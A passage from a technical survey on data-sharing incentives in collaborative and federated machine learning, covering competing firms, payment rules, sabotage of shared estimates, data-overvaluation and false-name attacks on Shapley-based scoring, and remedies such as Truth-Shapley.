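|---|---|---|---|
| Both get the full model | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Hospital 2 also pays a fee of 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Hospital 2 also pays a fee of 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hospital 2's model is worth 7, no fee | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hospital 2's model is worth 6.2, no fee | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The fees of 1 and 2 come from the two payment rules described earlier, neither of which accounts for competition. The fee of 1 satisfies hospital 1 only up to $\delta=2/3$. The fee of 2 leaves the hospitals with $3(1-\delta)$ and $1-\delta$, so both gain whenever a joint gain is possible. This fee works because each hospital pays the other the full value of its own improvement, and that improvement harms the other by only a fraction of that value.

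Weaker models waste value here too, but less than when the hospitals do not compete, because hospital 1 keeps some patients it would otherwise have lost. Both remedies are difficult to apply because only hospital 1 knows how many patients it expects to lose, and it has a reason to exaggerate the number.

Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, simulated payments among competing organisations that decide how much synthetic data to generate for a shared model. Stronger competition reduced both the amount they generated and their total welfare, and higher payments raised both. The payments go to organisations whose models have lower error on their own data, using low error as a proxy for contribution. This could overpay an organisation just because its data is easy to predict.

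### How much data a competitor must bring

The fraction $\delta$ depends on the market. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, derive the effects of sharing from a standard economic model instead of assuming them. Their example is a city with a few taxi companies that use data to schedule drivers. A company with $n$ records has an expected cost per unit of

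$$a+\frac{b}{n^{\beta}},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a harder learning task. Another parameter, $\gamma$, measures how similar the companies' services are, and approaches 1 when customers see them as nearly identical.

If two companies offer substitutes, each gains from sharing all its data only if the other holds a large enough fraction of their combined data. With $\beta=1$ and fairly different services ($\gamma=0.4$), the formulas give a threshold of about 31% when the companies choose how much to supply and 32% when they choose prices. With similar services ($\gamma=0.8$), the thresholds rise to 39% and 43%. Competition on price is fiercer, so a company needs more data from its partner to make up for strengthening a competitor. If the task is harder ($\beta=0.5$), the thresholds for similar services fall to 37% and 42%, because extra records keep cutting costs for longer.

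Companies that fall short of the threshold might still share part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov model the negotiation as a bargain that maximises the product of the two companies' gains. The smaller company always shares everything, but the larger one may share very little. For a company with 10,000 records, $\gamma=0.8$ and $\beta=1$, their approximation gives:

| Smaller company's records, all shared | Records the larger company shares |
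|---|---|
| 8,000 | about 8,500 |
| 5,000 | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 | about 13 |

These results assume that all records come from the same distribution. A small company with data that the large one lacks should be able to bargain for more.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that compete on the quality of their predictions, such as hotel booking sites. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer. In the simplest case, market share is proportional to precision. If two firms have precisions of 0.7 and 0.5 alone and could both reach 0.8 by pooling, their profits are:

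| Arrangement | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.408 | 0.208 | 0.617 |
| Full sharing | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Equal-gain contract | 0.467 | 0.238 | 0.705 |

Full sharing always gives the highest total profit, but here firm 1 would turn it down. Under the equal-gain contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose, the firm with the most data receives everyone's records, and the others receive just enough for their precision to rise by the same percentage. Firm 2 reaches about 0.57, both profits rise by 14%, and neither firm gains market share from the other.

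The contract resembles the model-reward rule at $\rho=1$ but uses standalone values instead of Shapley values, so it gives no credit for data that is especially useful to others. This does no harm in Colin-Mourre and colleagues' setting, where firms' data differ only in quantity, but it would under-reward a small firm with unusual records. Colin-Mourre and colleagues also prove that if extra data has diminishing returns, no firm gains by hiding records.

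They tested the contract on hotel bookings from Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten simulated firms. Profits rose by between 8% and 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms held similar amounts of data. Returns did not always diminish in this data, but a single firm that hid records still gained at most 0.038%. When two firms hid records, the largest gain was 1.4%. Customers' response to better predictions was modeled rather than observed, so the test is weak evidence of how many customers a real booking site would lose.

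### Joining because the others will

With two firms, refusing to share means that nobody shares. In a larger group, the others may go ahead anyway. Suppose three identical firms have models worth 5 alone, 7 for any pair and 8 for all three, and each loses 0.4 of each competitor's gain. If all three join, each has a net gain of $3-0.4\times6=0.6$. A firm that stays out while the other two pool their data loses $0.4\times4=1.6$. It would therefore pay up to 2.2 to join, although paying that much leaves it worse off than if the collaboration had never existed. (The other two would rather keep it out, since they gain 1.2 each as a pair.)

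*Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2020) proposes charging a firm exactly this difference between its position inside and outside the collaboration, which the paper calls the maximal exploitation payment. It proves that no rule can collect more without driving firms away, and that firms gain nothing by hiding data, provided that the effect of a firm's own model on its profit is separate from the effect of its competitors' models. In simulations, the platform's revenue sometimes exceeded the total value to the firms, because firms lost so much by staying out. Individual rationality therefore gives competitors little protection if it compares joining only with being left out.

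Competition can also make it inefficient to give anyone a better model. In the paper's linear example, a firm should get the best model only if its own benefit exceeds the total harm to the others. If each competitor loses 0.4 for every 1 the firm gains, three identical firms meet this condition, since $1-0.8$ is positive, but four do not, since $1-1.2$ is negative.

Growth in the market makes agreement easier. The paper gives a firm with model quality $q_i$ a profit of

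$$q_i\,Q^{\alpha}=\frac{q_i}{Q}\,Q^{1+\alpha},$$

where $Q$ is the sum of all firms' qualities. This is proportional sharing of a pool with elasticity $1+\alpha$, except that customers supply and divide the pool instead of a mediator. As before, a competitor's improvement hurts a firm only when the elasticity is below 1. If it is at least 1, the mediator can simply give everyone the best model for free.

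The paper searched numerically for two-firm mechanisms that are truthful and efficient, need no outside money, and leave neither firm worse off than if it had stayed out. It found none when the market's size was fixed. When the market grew by about a third of a percent for each 1% rise in total quality, such mechanisms existed even if one firm might have thousands of times as much data as the other.

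### Spoiling a competitor's model

A firm can also join and then damage what its competitors receive. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner et al., 2023) first considers firms that each send a server an estimate of an unknown average. The server returns the mean of their messages. A firm's reward rises with its competitors' errors and falls with its own. It can add random noise to its message and subtract that noise from the result it gets back, so only its competitors' estimates get worse. Without payments, there is no equilibrium in which every firm adds a limited amount of noise, because a firm always gains by adding more as long as its competitors rely on the result at all.

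Their remedy charges each firm $C$ times the squared distance between its message and the mean message, then distributes the money among the other firms. With $N$ firms, noise of variance $s^2$ adds $s^2/N^2$ to each competitor's expected error, and it raises the firm's own net charge by

$$C\,\frac{(N-1)^2-1}{N^2}\,s^2.$$

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if $C$ is greater than $1/[(N-1)^2-1]$, which is $1/3$ for three firms and $1/80$ for ten. With two firms, no value of $C$ works, because both are equally far from their mean and the charges cancel. When everyone is honest, the expected net payment is zero.

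The penalty alone cannot make joining worthwhile. With three firms, Dorner and colleagues' guarantee of participation holds only if a firm gives its own error more than 75% of the weight it gives its competitors' average error. With ten firms, 12% is enough, because one honest firm does little to improve the others' estimates.

Where firms cannot pay, the server can return a noisier result to those whose messages look suspicious. But this does not deter a firm that ignores the result, so such a firm can sabotage the others freely. Dorner and colleagues originally overlooked this case and found the missing condition while using a language model to try to formalise their proofs. In experiments on handwriting and tweets, firms did best by adding almost no noise to their messages when the payments were large enough, even though neural networks do not meet the conditions of the proofs.

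Contributors can gain from manipulating training even when they do not compete. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) considers contributors who want only a model that suits their own data. In one example, four contributors choose a single number, and the average of their losses is lowest at 1.25. The first contributor would prefer 0. By tripling its updates, it moves the result to about 0.94, which cuts its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third contributor's from 3.69 to 5.39. A mediator that sees exaggerated updates therefore cannot conclude that the sender is trying to hurt a competitor.

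Differences in data also make penalties for disagreement unfair, because a hospital with unusual patients may be far from the average when it is honest. Chakarov and colleagues charge for the size of an update instead:

$$p_i=C\Bigl[\lVert m_i\rVert^2-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert m_j\rVert^2\Bigr],$$

where $m_i$ is contributor $i$'s update. The payments add up to zero, and an honest update in an unusual direction costs nothing extra if its size is typical. A hospital whose honest updates are larger than average still has to pay. In tests with three contributors, one of which scaled up its updates, the charge removed the benefit of doing so for handwriting and for predicting the next character in Shakespeare. For tweets, exaggeration had barely helped to begin with.

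### What relative pay teaches about data

Employers face a similar problem when they pay workers according to rank, because a worker can then get ahead by hindering a colleague. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that when workers are rewarded relative to each other, smaller pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* finds that committing to identical pay removes team members' reason to sabotage each other for better terms.

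This reasoning applies directly to a pool that the mediator divides. Suppose two contributors have scores of 30 and 20 and share a fixed pool of 100 in proportion to their scores. If the first can reduce the second's score to 10, its payment rises from 60 to 75. If the mediator instead divides half the pool equally and the rest by score, the same sabotage raises its payment by 7.5 instead of 15. But like any equal split, this weakens the incentive to collect data.

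The argument about salaries does not apply to firms competing for customers, because a mediator does not set the gap between their profits the way an employer sets the gap between salaries. If the mediator gives the firms more equal models, the leader loses its advantage. Hospital 1 refused to share for this reason. More equal rewards can therefore reduce quarrels over credit but make the strongest firm less willing to join.

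### Drug companies that trained together

Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained models together in MELLODDY, a project that its technical partner Kubermatic describes as collaboration "in their core competitive space". According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, they jointly trained the lower part of a neural network, the trunk. Each company added its own upper part, which predicted the results of its own laboratory tests. All the companies therefore used the same trunk, as in a scheme with $\rho=0$, but each kept the part most specific to its research.

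*MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies improved their models. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the improvements modest, with the shared training closing 4% and 2% of the gap to a perfect score on two measures of accuracy. According to World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*, the budget was about €18.4 million, of which the drug companies paid €10 million. A partnership between the European Union and the industry also provided funding. Such a subsidy lowers the cost of joining for every company, whereas compensation would go to those with the most to lose.

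The size of the group may also have helped. Suppose each of ten companies gains 1 from joining, and the tenth company's data raises each competitor's gain from 0.95 to 1. Even if the tenth company loses as much as its data adds to its nine competitors' gains, it loses only 0.45, less than the 1 it gains. The MELLODDY companies did not try combining the shared trunk with rewards graded by contribution, so the project cannot show whether such rewards would have brought in more data.

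Contributors can keep $\delta$ low without any payments by limiting a collaboration to uses where they are not rivals. In the eTRANSAFE project, drug companies shared safety information from over 10,000 studies, which *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes as precompetitive research. But even when firms restrict how a model is used, the records they share can reveal information about their research. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that companies are often unwilling to share their compound libraries, even for compounds that failed. Federated training reduces this problem, and *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) reports that five companies are testing it for antibodies and other biologic drugs in a pilot called FAITE.

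Firms can also take the more drastic step of avoiding competitors altogether. Nguyen, Huynh and Pham describe a method for forming groups in which no firm's contribution reaches a competitor or a competitor's supporters. But competitors often hold the most useful data, because they serve the same kinds of customers. Eli Lilly's TuneLab partly avoids this dilemma by pairing a large company with small ones. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, a large firm would share almost nothing with small competitors, so Lilly presumably sees TuneLab's members more as partners than as rivals.

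## Raising one's share by misreporting or copying data

A contributor can raise its score without improving the model. It can misreport while the mediator is valuing the data, or join under several names, each with a copy of the same records. Neither trick necessarily damages the final model, so customers may never notice. If the mediator is dividing a fixed pool of rewards, the cheat's gain comes out of the other contributors' shares.

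### Interfering with the valuation

A federated mediator that asks contributors to retrain for each coalition, using only the data it specifies, cannot see whether they comply. Zheng and colleagues point out that a contributor can therefore alter the coalition values used to compute its own score, an attack they call data overvaluation.

The attack works when the mediator values parts of a contributor's data separately. A hospital might supply one block of records from its cancer ward and another from its emergency department, and the mediator may want to know which block is worth using again. Suppose contributor 1 holds blocks a and b, and contributor 2 holds block c. With the model values below, the Shapley values are 0.233 each for a and b and 0.333 for c, so contributor 1 scores 0.467 in total. Multiplying each model's value by a fixed weight and adding the results gives the same 0.467:

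| Blocks used in training | Value of the model | Weight in contributor 1's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| b | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| c | 0.5 | −1/3 |
| a and b | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| a and c | 0.7 | −1/6 |
| b and c | 0.7 | −1/6 |
| a, b and c | 0.8 | 2/3 |

A better model trained on a and c affects contributor 1's score in two ways. It raises the measured contribution of a when added to c, but it lowers the contribution of b when added afterwards, and the second effect is larger. In general, a training run has a positive weight in a contributor's Shapley value if the contributor supplies a larger fraction of that run's blocks than of all the blocks. Contributor 1 supplies two thirds of all the blocks but only half of those in the run with a and c, so that run has a negative weight.

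Contributor 1 therefore wants the runs with negative weights to go badly. It takes no part in training on c alone, but it can send useless updates in the runs that combine c with a or b, so that the model is worth only 0.5, the same as with c alone. It can also improve runs with positive weights. When the mediator asks for a alone, contributor 1 can secretly train on b as well, which raises the result from 0.4 to 0.6. It can do the same when the mediator asks for b.

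| What contributor 1 does | Contributor 1's score | Contributor 2's score | Contributor 1's share of a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.467 | 0.333 | 58.3% |
| Spoils the runs with c | 0.533 | 0.267 | 66.7% |
| Also inflates a and b to 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 75.0% |

A mediator could spot a contradiction in the last row, where block a appears to be worth 0.6 alone but only 0.5 together with c. If contributor 1 inflates a and b to only 0.5, the contradiction disappears and contributor 1 still gets 70.8% of the pool.

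The balanced reward compares each block with the average block. For contributor 1's two blocks, it equals three times their total score minus twice the total value. If contributor 1 is honest, the reward is $3\times0.467-2\times0.8=-0.2$, so the contributor pays 0.2. If contributor 1 spoils the runs with c, it pays nothing, and if it also inflates a and b to 0.6, it receives 0.2.

### How much simulated attackers gained

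Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks, including bank marketing, apartment rents, image recognition and text classification. Three contributors held between 9 and 11 blocks of differing data, and in each run one of them, chosen at random, attacked while the other two were honest. The experiments covered three kinds of federated learning, in which contributors send the server either their trained models, numerical representations of their records, or predictions on a public data set.

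The attacker trained on its whole data set to improve a result and flipped the features of its records to spoil one. When contributors send a representation of each record, the count would reveal extra records, so the attacker instead reshuffled its data into new blocks of the original sizes. Each new block resembled the attacker's whole data set and usually trained a better model than the block it replaced.

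The table shows average changes over 15 repetitions of each combination of task and method. In the right-hand columns, the attacker did not know which blocks the other contributors were using.

| Score | Attacker's score | Others' total | Attacker's score, others' blocks hidden | Others' total, others' blocks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0 | +97% | 0 |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% | +92% | −18% |
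| Shapley | +77% | −90% | +52% | −45% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | −71% | +74% | +23% |

These percentages understate the gains because they are symmetric percentage changes, normally defined as the change divided by the average of the old and new values. By that definition, a score that rises from 100 to 225 has increased by 77%, rather than 125%. The results also varied widely, with the attacker's leave-one-out value rising by 6.5% in one setting and 187% in another.

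Leave-one-out values are easy to inflate because they can be small differences between large numbers. In the three-block example, a and b each have a leave-one-out value of 0.1 (0.8 minus 0.7). If contributor 1 spoils the two runs that combine c with only one of a and b, both differences grow to 0.3 and contributor 1's total rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Contributor 2's value stays at 0.2 because it depends on the run with a and b, where contributor 1 uses all its data.

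Hiding the other contributors' blocks does not always stop a contributor from gaining by cheating. Simulated attackers estimated the average weight from the blocks the mediator asked them for, and their Shapley values still rose by 52%. Hiding the blocks would work in the three-block example, where a request for block a alone could belong to a run with a weight of 1/6 or −1/6. If both are equally likely, contributor 1 cannot expect to gain by cheating.

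With Banzhaf values, hiding the blocks raised the attacker's score even further. A run's Banzhaf weight is positive for a contributor when the run includes more than half of that contributor's blocks, so the attacker always knows how to raise its own score. With the blocks hidden, it can't tell when it is also raising the others' scores, so it manipulates runs that an informed attacker would not manipulate. This is probably why the others' total rose by 23%.

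When payments were based on Shapley values, the uninformed attacker gained 52% under proportional sharing and 132% under the balanced reward. Zheng and colleagues report the same two figures for an informed attacker, which looks like a mistake. The informed attacker's score rose by 77%, and its proportional payment would have to rise by the same percentage because Shapley values always add up to the value of the full model.

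The attack can also harm later models. If the mediator keeps only the blocks with above-average Shapley values for the next round of training, inflated scores lead it to choose worse data. This reduced the quality of the resulting models by 8.3% on average, and by more than 30% in one text task.

### Scoring whole data sets first

Truth-Shapley is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. The mediator first calculates each contributor's Shapley value using only models to which every participant supplies its whole data set. In the example, this gives

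$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.6+0.8-0.5)=0.45,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5+0.8-0.6)=0.35.$$

The models trained on a with c and on b with c appear in neither formula. The mediator needs them only afterwards, when it divides contributor 1's 0.45 between a and b. It calculates that contributor 1 would have scored 0.3 with either a or b alone, then applies the Shapley formula again, which gives each block 0.225. If contributor 1 spoils only the run with a and c, a drops to 0.175 and b rises to 0.275, but the total stays at 0.45 and contributor 2 loses nothing.

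Zheng and colleagues prove that Truth-Shapley is Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that a contributor who reports honestly expects the highest possible score for itself and the lowest possible total for the others, given its beliefs about what they will submit. They also describe every linear score with this property. Training runs that use only part of a contributor's data must have no weight in its score or in the others' total. Runs that use all of its data, except the one that trains the full model, must never have negative weight in its score or positive weight in the others' total.

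Ignoring partial data sets is not enough by itself. If the mediator calculated Banzhaf values from whole data sets, a group of four contributors would fail the test. A better model for any three of them raises the combined score of two members by more than it lowers the fourth contributor's score, so the remaining member of the three might prefer a worse result. This cannot happen under the Shapley value, because the efficiency axiom means that any gain for one contributor is a loss for the rest.

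Truth-Shapley satisfies efficiency and linearity and treats contributors symmetrically, but it can value interchangeable blocks differently when they have different owners. Suppose blocks a, b and c are interchangeable, and any one of them is worth 0.5, any two 0.7 and all three 0.8. The ordinary Shapley value gives each block 0.267. Truth-Shapley gives c 0.3 and gives a and b 0.25 each, only because a and b belong to the same contributor.

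The axiom for blocks that do not interact with others holds only in a similarly restricted form. Zheng and colleagues also state that Truth-Shapley gives equal scores to two blocks of the same contributor if they add the same value to that contributor's other blocks, but the scores can differ if only one of the two overlaps with another contributor's data. The scores are equal if both blocks add the same amount to their owner's score.

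With three contributors who hold three blocks each, Truth-Shapley requires values for 80 combinations, while ordinary block scores require 512. It also chose data about as well as the Shapley value when nobody attacked. Models trained on the highest-scoring blocks averaged 63.8 out of 100 with Truth-Shapley and 63.7 with the Shapley value, and models trained on above-average blocks averaged 66.1 and 67.5, respectively. But in one test with handwritten digits, training on the above-average blocks gave an accuracy of 64.4% with Truth-Shapley and 78.6% with the Shapley value.

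Truth-Shapley scores did not change at all in the attack experiments because of how the simulated attacker was designed. It manipulated a run only when the run's weight gave it a reason to. Under Truth-Shapley, the only runs with any weight in the attacker's total already used its whole data set, so it reported honestly. This result illustrates the theorem, but it does not test whether a more inventive attacker could succeed.

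The theorem also covers only contributors' totals. Suppose that next year the mediator will buy updates to any block that scores at least 0.25. If contributor 1 is honest, both its blocks score 0.225 and it sells nothing. If it spoils the run with a and c, b scores 0.275 and the contributor makes a sale.

### Data held back during training

Zheng and colleagues' proof assumes that each contributor believes its real, complete data set is the best data it can submit. If contributor 1 used better data only during the valuation and raised the value of its standalone model from 0.6 to 0.7, its Truth-Shapley score would rise from 0.45 to 0.5. Zheng and colleagues argue that a contributor with better data would already have used it to train the full model, because a better model brings larger rewards.

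That is a reasonable assumption when revenue grows with the model, but it can fail when the pool is fixed. Suppose contributor 1 secretly trains the full model on a alone, so that the model is worth 0.7 instead of 0.8, and then uses both blocks to train its standalone model. The scores are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.6+0.7-0.5)=0.4,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5+0.7-0.6)=0.3.$$

Contributor 1's score has fallen, but its share of the pool has risen from 56.3% to 57.1%. If contributor 2 is a competitor, contributor 1 has also denied that competitor the benefits of b. If the pool were proportional to the model's value, contributor 1 would lose money by doing this, but firms that compete for customers might do it anyway.

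Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes a contributor who wants to damage the final model as well as inflate its own score. They do not count a contributor who adds noise to protect privacy as such an attacker, since it still wants the largest reward it can get while keeping that protection.

Some mediators avoid retraining by scoring the updates that contributors send during ordinary training, but a contributor can manipulate these updates too. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor that adds a small batch of synthetic records to its real ones in each round. It chooses kinds of examples that its real data lacks, such as a category of image. It then adjusts these records until they push the model in the direction it is already moving, by an amount that looks normal.

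In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's measured contribution rose consistently while the model's accuracy held steady, and defences that look for unusual updates did not detect the attack. In the example they show, most honest contributors' shares fell, but a few stayed the same or rose slightly. The attacker does not need to see anyone else's data or updates, because it can infer which direction of update is useful from successive versions of the shared model.

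A mediator that collects the raw records can prevent the data overvaluation attack by doing all the retraining itself, but contributors can still manipulate the records they submit. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang et al. (2025) inflated payments based on data scores by 185% to 643% with an attack that only needed to query the model. The attack exploited the tendency of many scoring methods to rate unusual examples as especially influential.

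### Copies under several names

Copying is simpler than any of these attacks, and it works even if the mediator does all the training. Suppose two contributors hold identical data, so each gets half of the pool under the Shapley value. If one of them registers under $k$ names, the mediator sees $k+1$ identical data sets and divides the money equally among them. The copier then receives

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

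of the pool, which is two thirds with two names and 90% with nine.

When the data sets only partly overlap, copying wins credit for the overlap. Recall the two hospitals whose data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, so the overlap is 4. If hospital 1 registers under $k$ names, its total Shapley value is

$$7-\frac{4}{k+1}.$$

Hospital 1's total score is 5 with one name, 5.67 with two and 6 with three, and it approaches 7 as the number of names grows. Hospital 2's score falls from 3 towards 1, the value it adds to hospital 1's data. In each order of joining, only the first of hospital 1's names adds anything. With more names, hospital 1 is more likely to have one that joins before hospital 2 and gets the credit for the records both hospitals hold.

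*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that each further copy raises the copier's total Shapley value or leaves it unchanged, provided that data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. The first copy brings the largest gain, and as the number of copies grows, the total approaches the value of the copier's data alone.

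Copying instead lowers a contributor's share when the contributors' data is complementary. If a model is worthless without both contributors' data, each normally gets half. A contributor that registers under $k$ names gets only $1/(k+1)$ in total, because its copies can replace one another while its partner remains essential.

If both hospitals copy, they compete in the same way as contributors who collect data for a fixed pool. If hospital 1 uses $k$ names and hospital 2 uses $m$, hospital 1 scores $3+4k/(k+m)$. If each name costs 0.1 to set up, both hospitals end up with ten names and spend 1 each, which together is half the value of the overlap. Their scores are still 5 and 3, and the mediator has to value twenty names instead of two.

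### Robust scores and what they leave unpaid

No rule can pay out a fixed pool completely, pay identical data sets equally, and make copying unprofitable. If two owners submit identical data sets, the first two requirements give each owner half of the pool. If one of them also submits a copy under a second name, each of the three data sets earns a third, so that owner gets two thirds. A mediator that wants to prevent copying must therefore leave some of the money unpaid or find out who is behind each name.

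Han and colleagues study scores that leave some value unassigned. Under the Banzhaf value, a copier who submits the same data under a second name gets the same total, and adding more names reduces that total towards zero. Under leave-one-out, a single copy reduces the total to zero, but honest contributors with identical records also get zero. Han and colleagues also propose the Robust Shapley value, which gives less weight to what a contributor adds to small coalitions, where a copier gets most of its extra credit. For example, with three contributors, the weight on joining an empty coalition drops from 1/3 under the Shapley value to 1/6.

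The table shows these scores for the two hospitals. The last column shows hospital 1's share if the mediator rescales the scores to divide a fixed pool.

| Score | One name: hospitals 1 and 2 | Two names for hospital 1: hospitals 1 and 2 | Hospital 1's share of a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5 and 3 | 5.67 and 2.33 | 62.5% → 70.8% |
| Banzhaf | 5 and 3 | 5 and 2 | 62.5% → 71.4% |
| Robust Shapley | 5 and 3 | 3.33 and 1.5 | 62.5% → 69.0% |
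| Leave-one-out | 3 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 75% → 0% |

Rescaling therefore removes most of the protection against copying. The Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values prevent a copier's own score from rising, but copying also lowers hospital 2's score. When the mediator divides a fixed pool, hospital 1's share depends on both scores, so it can still rise. These scores deter copying only if the mediator pays a set price per unit of score and keeps what is left. Even then, a hospital that also gains when its rival earns less would have a reason to copy.

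This protection also reduces the rewards of honest contributors. If three contributors hold non-overlapping data worth 30, 20 and 10, the Robust Shapley value assigns them 25, 16.7 and 8.3, leaving 10 of the 60 unassigned even though nobody copied data. With ten contributors whose data do not overlap, about 30% of the value goes unassigned.

A copier might add a little noise to each copy so that the mediator does not recognise it. Han and colleagues prove that this gains the copier very little if the noisy copies are about as useful as the original to other contributors and add almost nothing to one another. The extra gain is at most the number of names multiplied by the small amount that one noisy copy can add to another, so a score that resists exact copies resists near-copies almost as well.

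A mediator could also compare the data sets directly and reduce the payment for similar ones. Suppose it halves a contributor's Shapley value once for every identical data set registered under another name. Two honest contributors with identical data worth 1 would each get 0.25 instead of 0.5. If one of them then registers the same data under a second name, the copier's total falls to 0.167 and the honest contributor's payment falls to 0.083. Copying no longer raises the copier's payment, but it reduces the honest contributor's payment even more than the copier's.

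The deposits in Ohrimenko and colleagues' market also discourage contributors from joining under extra names, since each name needs its own deposit. However, the deposits place the greatest burden on the contributor with the weakest model.

### Working out who owns each name

If the mediator knows that two names belong to the same hospital, it can merge them before calculating any scores. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) groups names or data that appear to belong together, scores each group as a single contributor, and divides the group's payment among its members. It argues that if the mediator scores every name separately, adjusting the payments afterward can't achieve the same result, because the extra names have already changed the coalitions used to calculate the scores.

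It is hard for the mediator to decide which names belong together. If it merges names only because their data matches, it may group a copier with an honest contributor. An equal split per name then gives the copier $k/(k+1)$ of the group's payment again, although contributors outside the group are safe.

Mistaken merges can also hurt honest contributors. If a mediator treated the two hospitals as one and divided their joint value of 8 equally, hospital 1 would get 4 instead of 5. In experiments in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, three ways of dividing a group's payment gave results that differed by an order of magnitude when the mediator merged groups by mistake. Dividing by count halved the effect of such mistakes. The method can also require much more computation than ordinary Shapley values when most of the data is unique, because there are many groups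 to score.

### Splitting real data among subsidiaries

A contributor can also gain by splitting its data among several names without copying anything. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. It is harder to detect than copying because every record is real and appears only once.

Under Truth-Shapley, a contributor can raise its total score by registering as several parties. In the three-block example, contributor 1 scores 0.45 as a single party. If it registers blocks a and b as separate companies, the mediator treats them as two contributors with Shapley values of 0.233 each, so its total rises to 0.467. Contributor 2's score falls from 0.35 to 0.333, although nobody's data has changed.

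Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a contributor's expected total score when all the records come from the same distribution and the average value $U(s)$ of a model trained on $s$ records satisfies

$$U(s+3)-3U(s+2)+3U(s+1)-U(s)>0.$$

When extra records have diminishing returns, this condition means that the gain from each one shrinks more and more slowly. For example, if one, two and three records are worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the gains are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so they shrink by 0.3 and then by 0.1. Many learning curves flatten in this way, so the condition is probably common.

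Lee and colleagues' solution is to calculate a Shapley value for every record and add up the values of each contributor's records. A contributor's total therefore stays the same however it or anyone else divides their data among companies. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity, versions of the other two Shapley axioms suited to groups, and the requirement that a contributor's score not change when other people's data is regrouped. They also provide an approximation in which the number of models to train grows only slightly faster than the number of records. It takes much less computation than an exact calculation but is still demanding for a large data set.

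However, scoring records separately brings back the problem that Truth-Shapley was meant to solve. In the three-block example, contributor 1 receives a total of 0.467 however many companies it registers, but it can raise that total to 0.533 by spoiling the training runs that include c. This conflict is general, because Zheng and colleagues proved that a linear score in federated learning can be truthful only if it ignores runs that use part of a contributor's data. Lee and colleagues' rule depends on those runs.

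A mediator that holds the raw records can use Lee and colleagues' rule because it does the retraining itself, but it still has to remove duplicates. A federated mediator is safer with Truth-Shapley, provided it can verify who owns each name. Verifying this should be easy when ten drug companies sign a contract, but much harder on an open data market where anyone can register.

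## Payments that reward truthful data

A mediator that verifies who owns each name and does all the training itself may still not know whether the records are genuine, because a contributor can copy rows, drop some or invent outcomes before submitting the data. Truth-Shapley does not prevent this, because its guarantee assumes that a contributor's real, complete data set is already the best one it could submit. Whether it is depends on how the mediator measures value. A measure that makes honesty the best choice when a contributor's reward depends only on its own data may stop doing so when the reward also depends on other people's data.

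### Formulas that reward copies and omissions

Suppose a hospital has records of four patients, three of whom recovered, and the model estimates the chance of recovery. The contributors have agreed on a prior that treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With all four records, the model gives the next patient a 67% chance.

One way to value data is by how far it moves the model's posterior from its prior, as in the scheme that lets contributors choose their own level of privacy. The hospital scores 0.36 if it submits its data honestly, but 0.76 if it submits each record three times and 0.64 if it leaves out the patient who did not recover.

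Information gain has the same weakness. If ten records are used to estimate an average, and the prior is as uncertain as a single record, the gain is $\tfrac12\ln 11\approx1.20$. Three copies of each record raise it to $\tfrac12\ln 31\approx1.72$. Another measure, volume, grows as the inputs spread out. It is $\sqrt{|X^\top X|}$, where $X$ is the table of inputs. With $f$ input variables, $k$ copies of the table multiply the volume by $k^{f/2}$, so three copies of a table with four variables score nine times as much as one. Sim, Fan and colleagues give the factor as $\sqrt k$, which is right only for a single input variable. In regression, information gain and volume also do not depend on the outcomes, so a hospital could submit real test results with invented diagnoses and get the same score.

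Testing the model on held-out patients catches invented diagnoses, but contributors who know the test set can tailor their data to it. Zheng, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, describe a contributor that has far more positive than negative examples and knows that the test set is half positive. It discards some of its positive examples to match, though the mediator may need them later for another task. In their simulations, copying part of a data set raised test accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. They say that adding random records and deleting records also improved the test score, but in their own figures accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.80 when random records were added and stayed at 0.86 when records were deleted.

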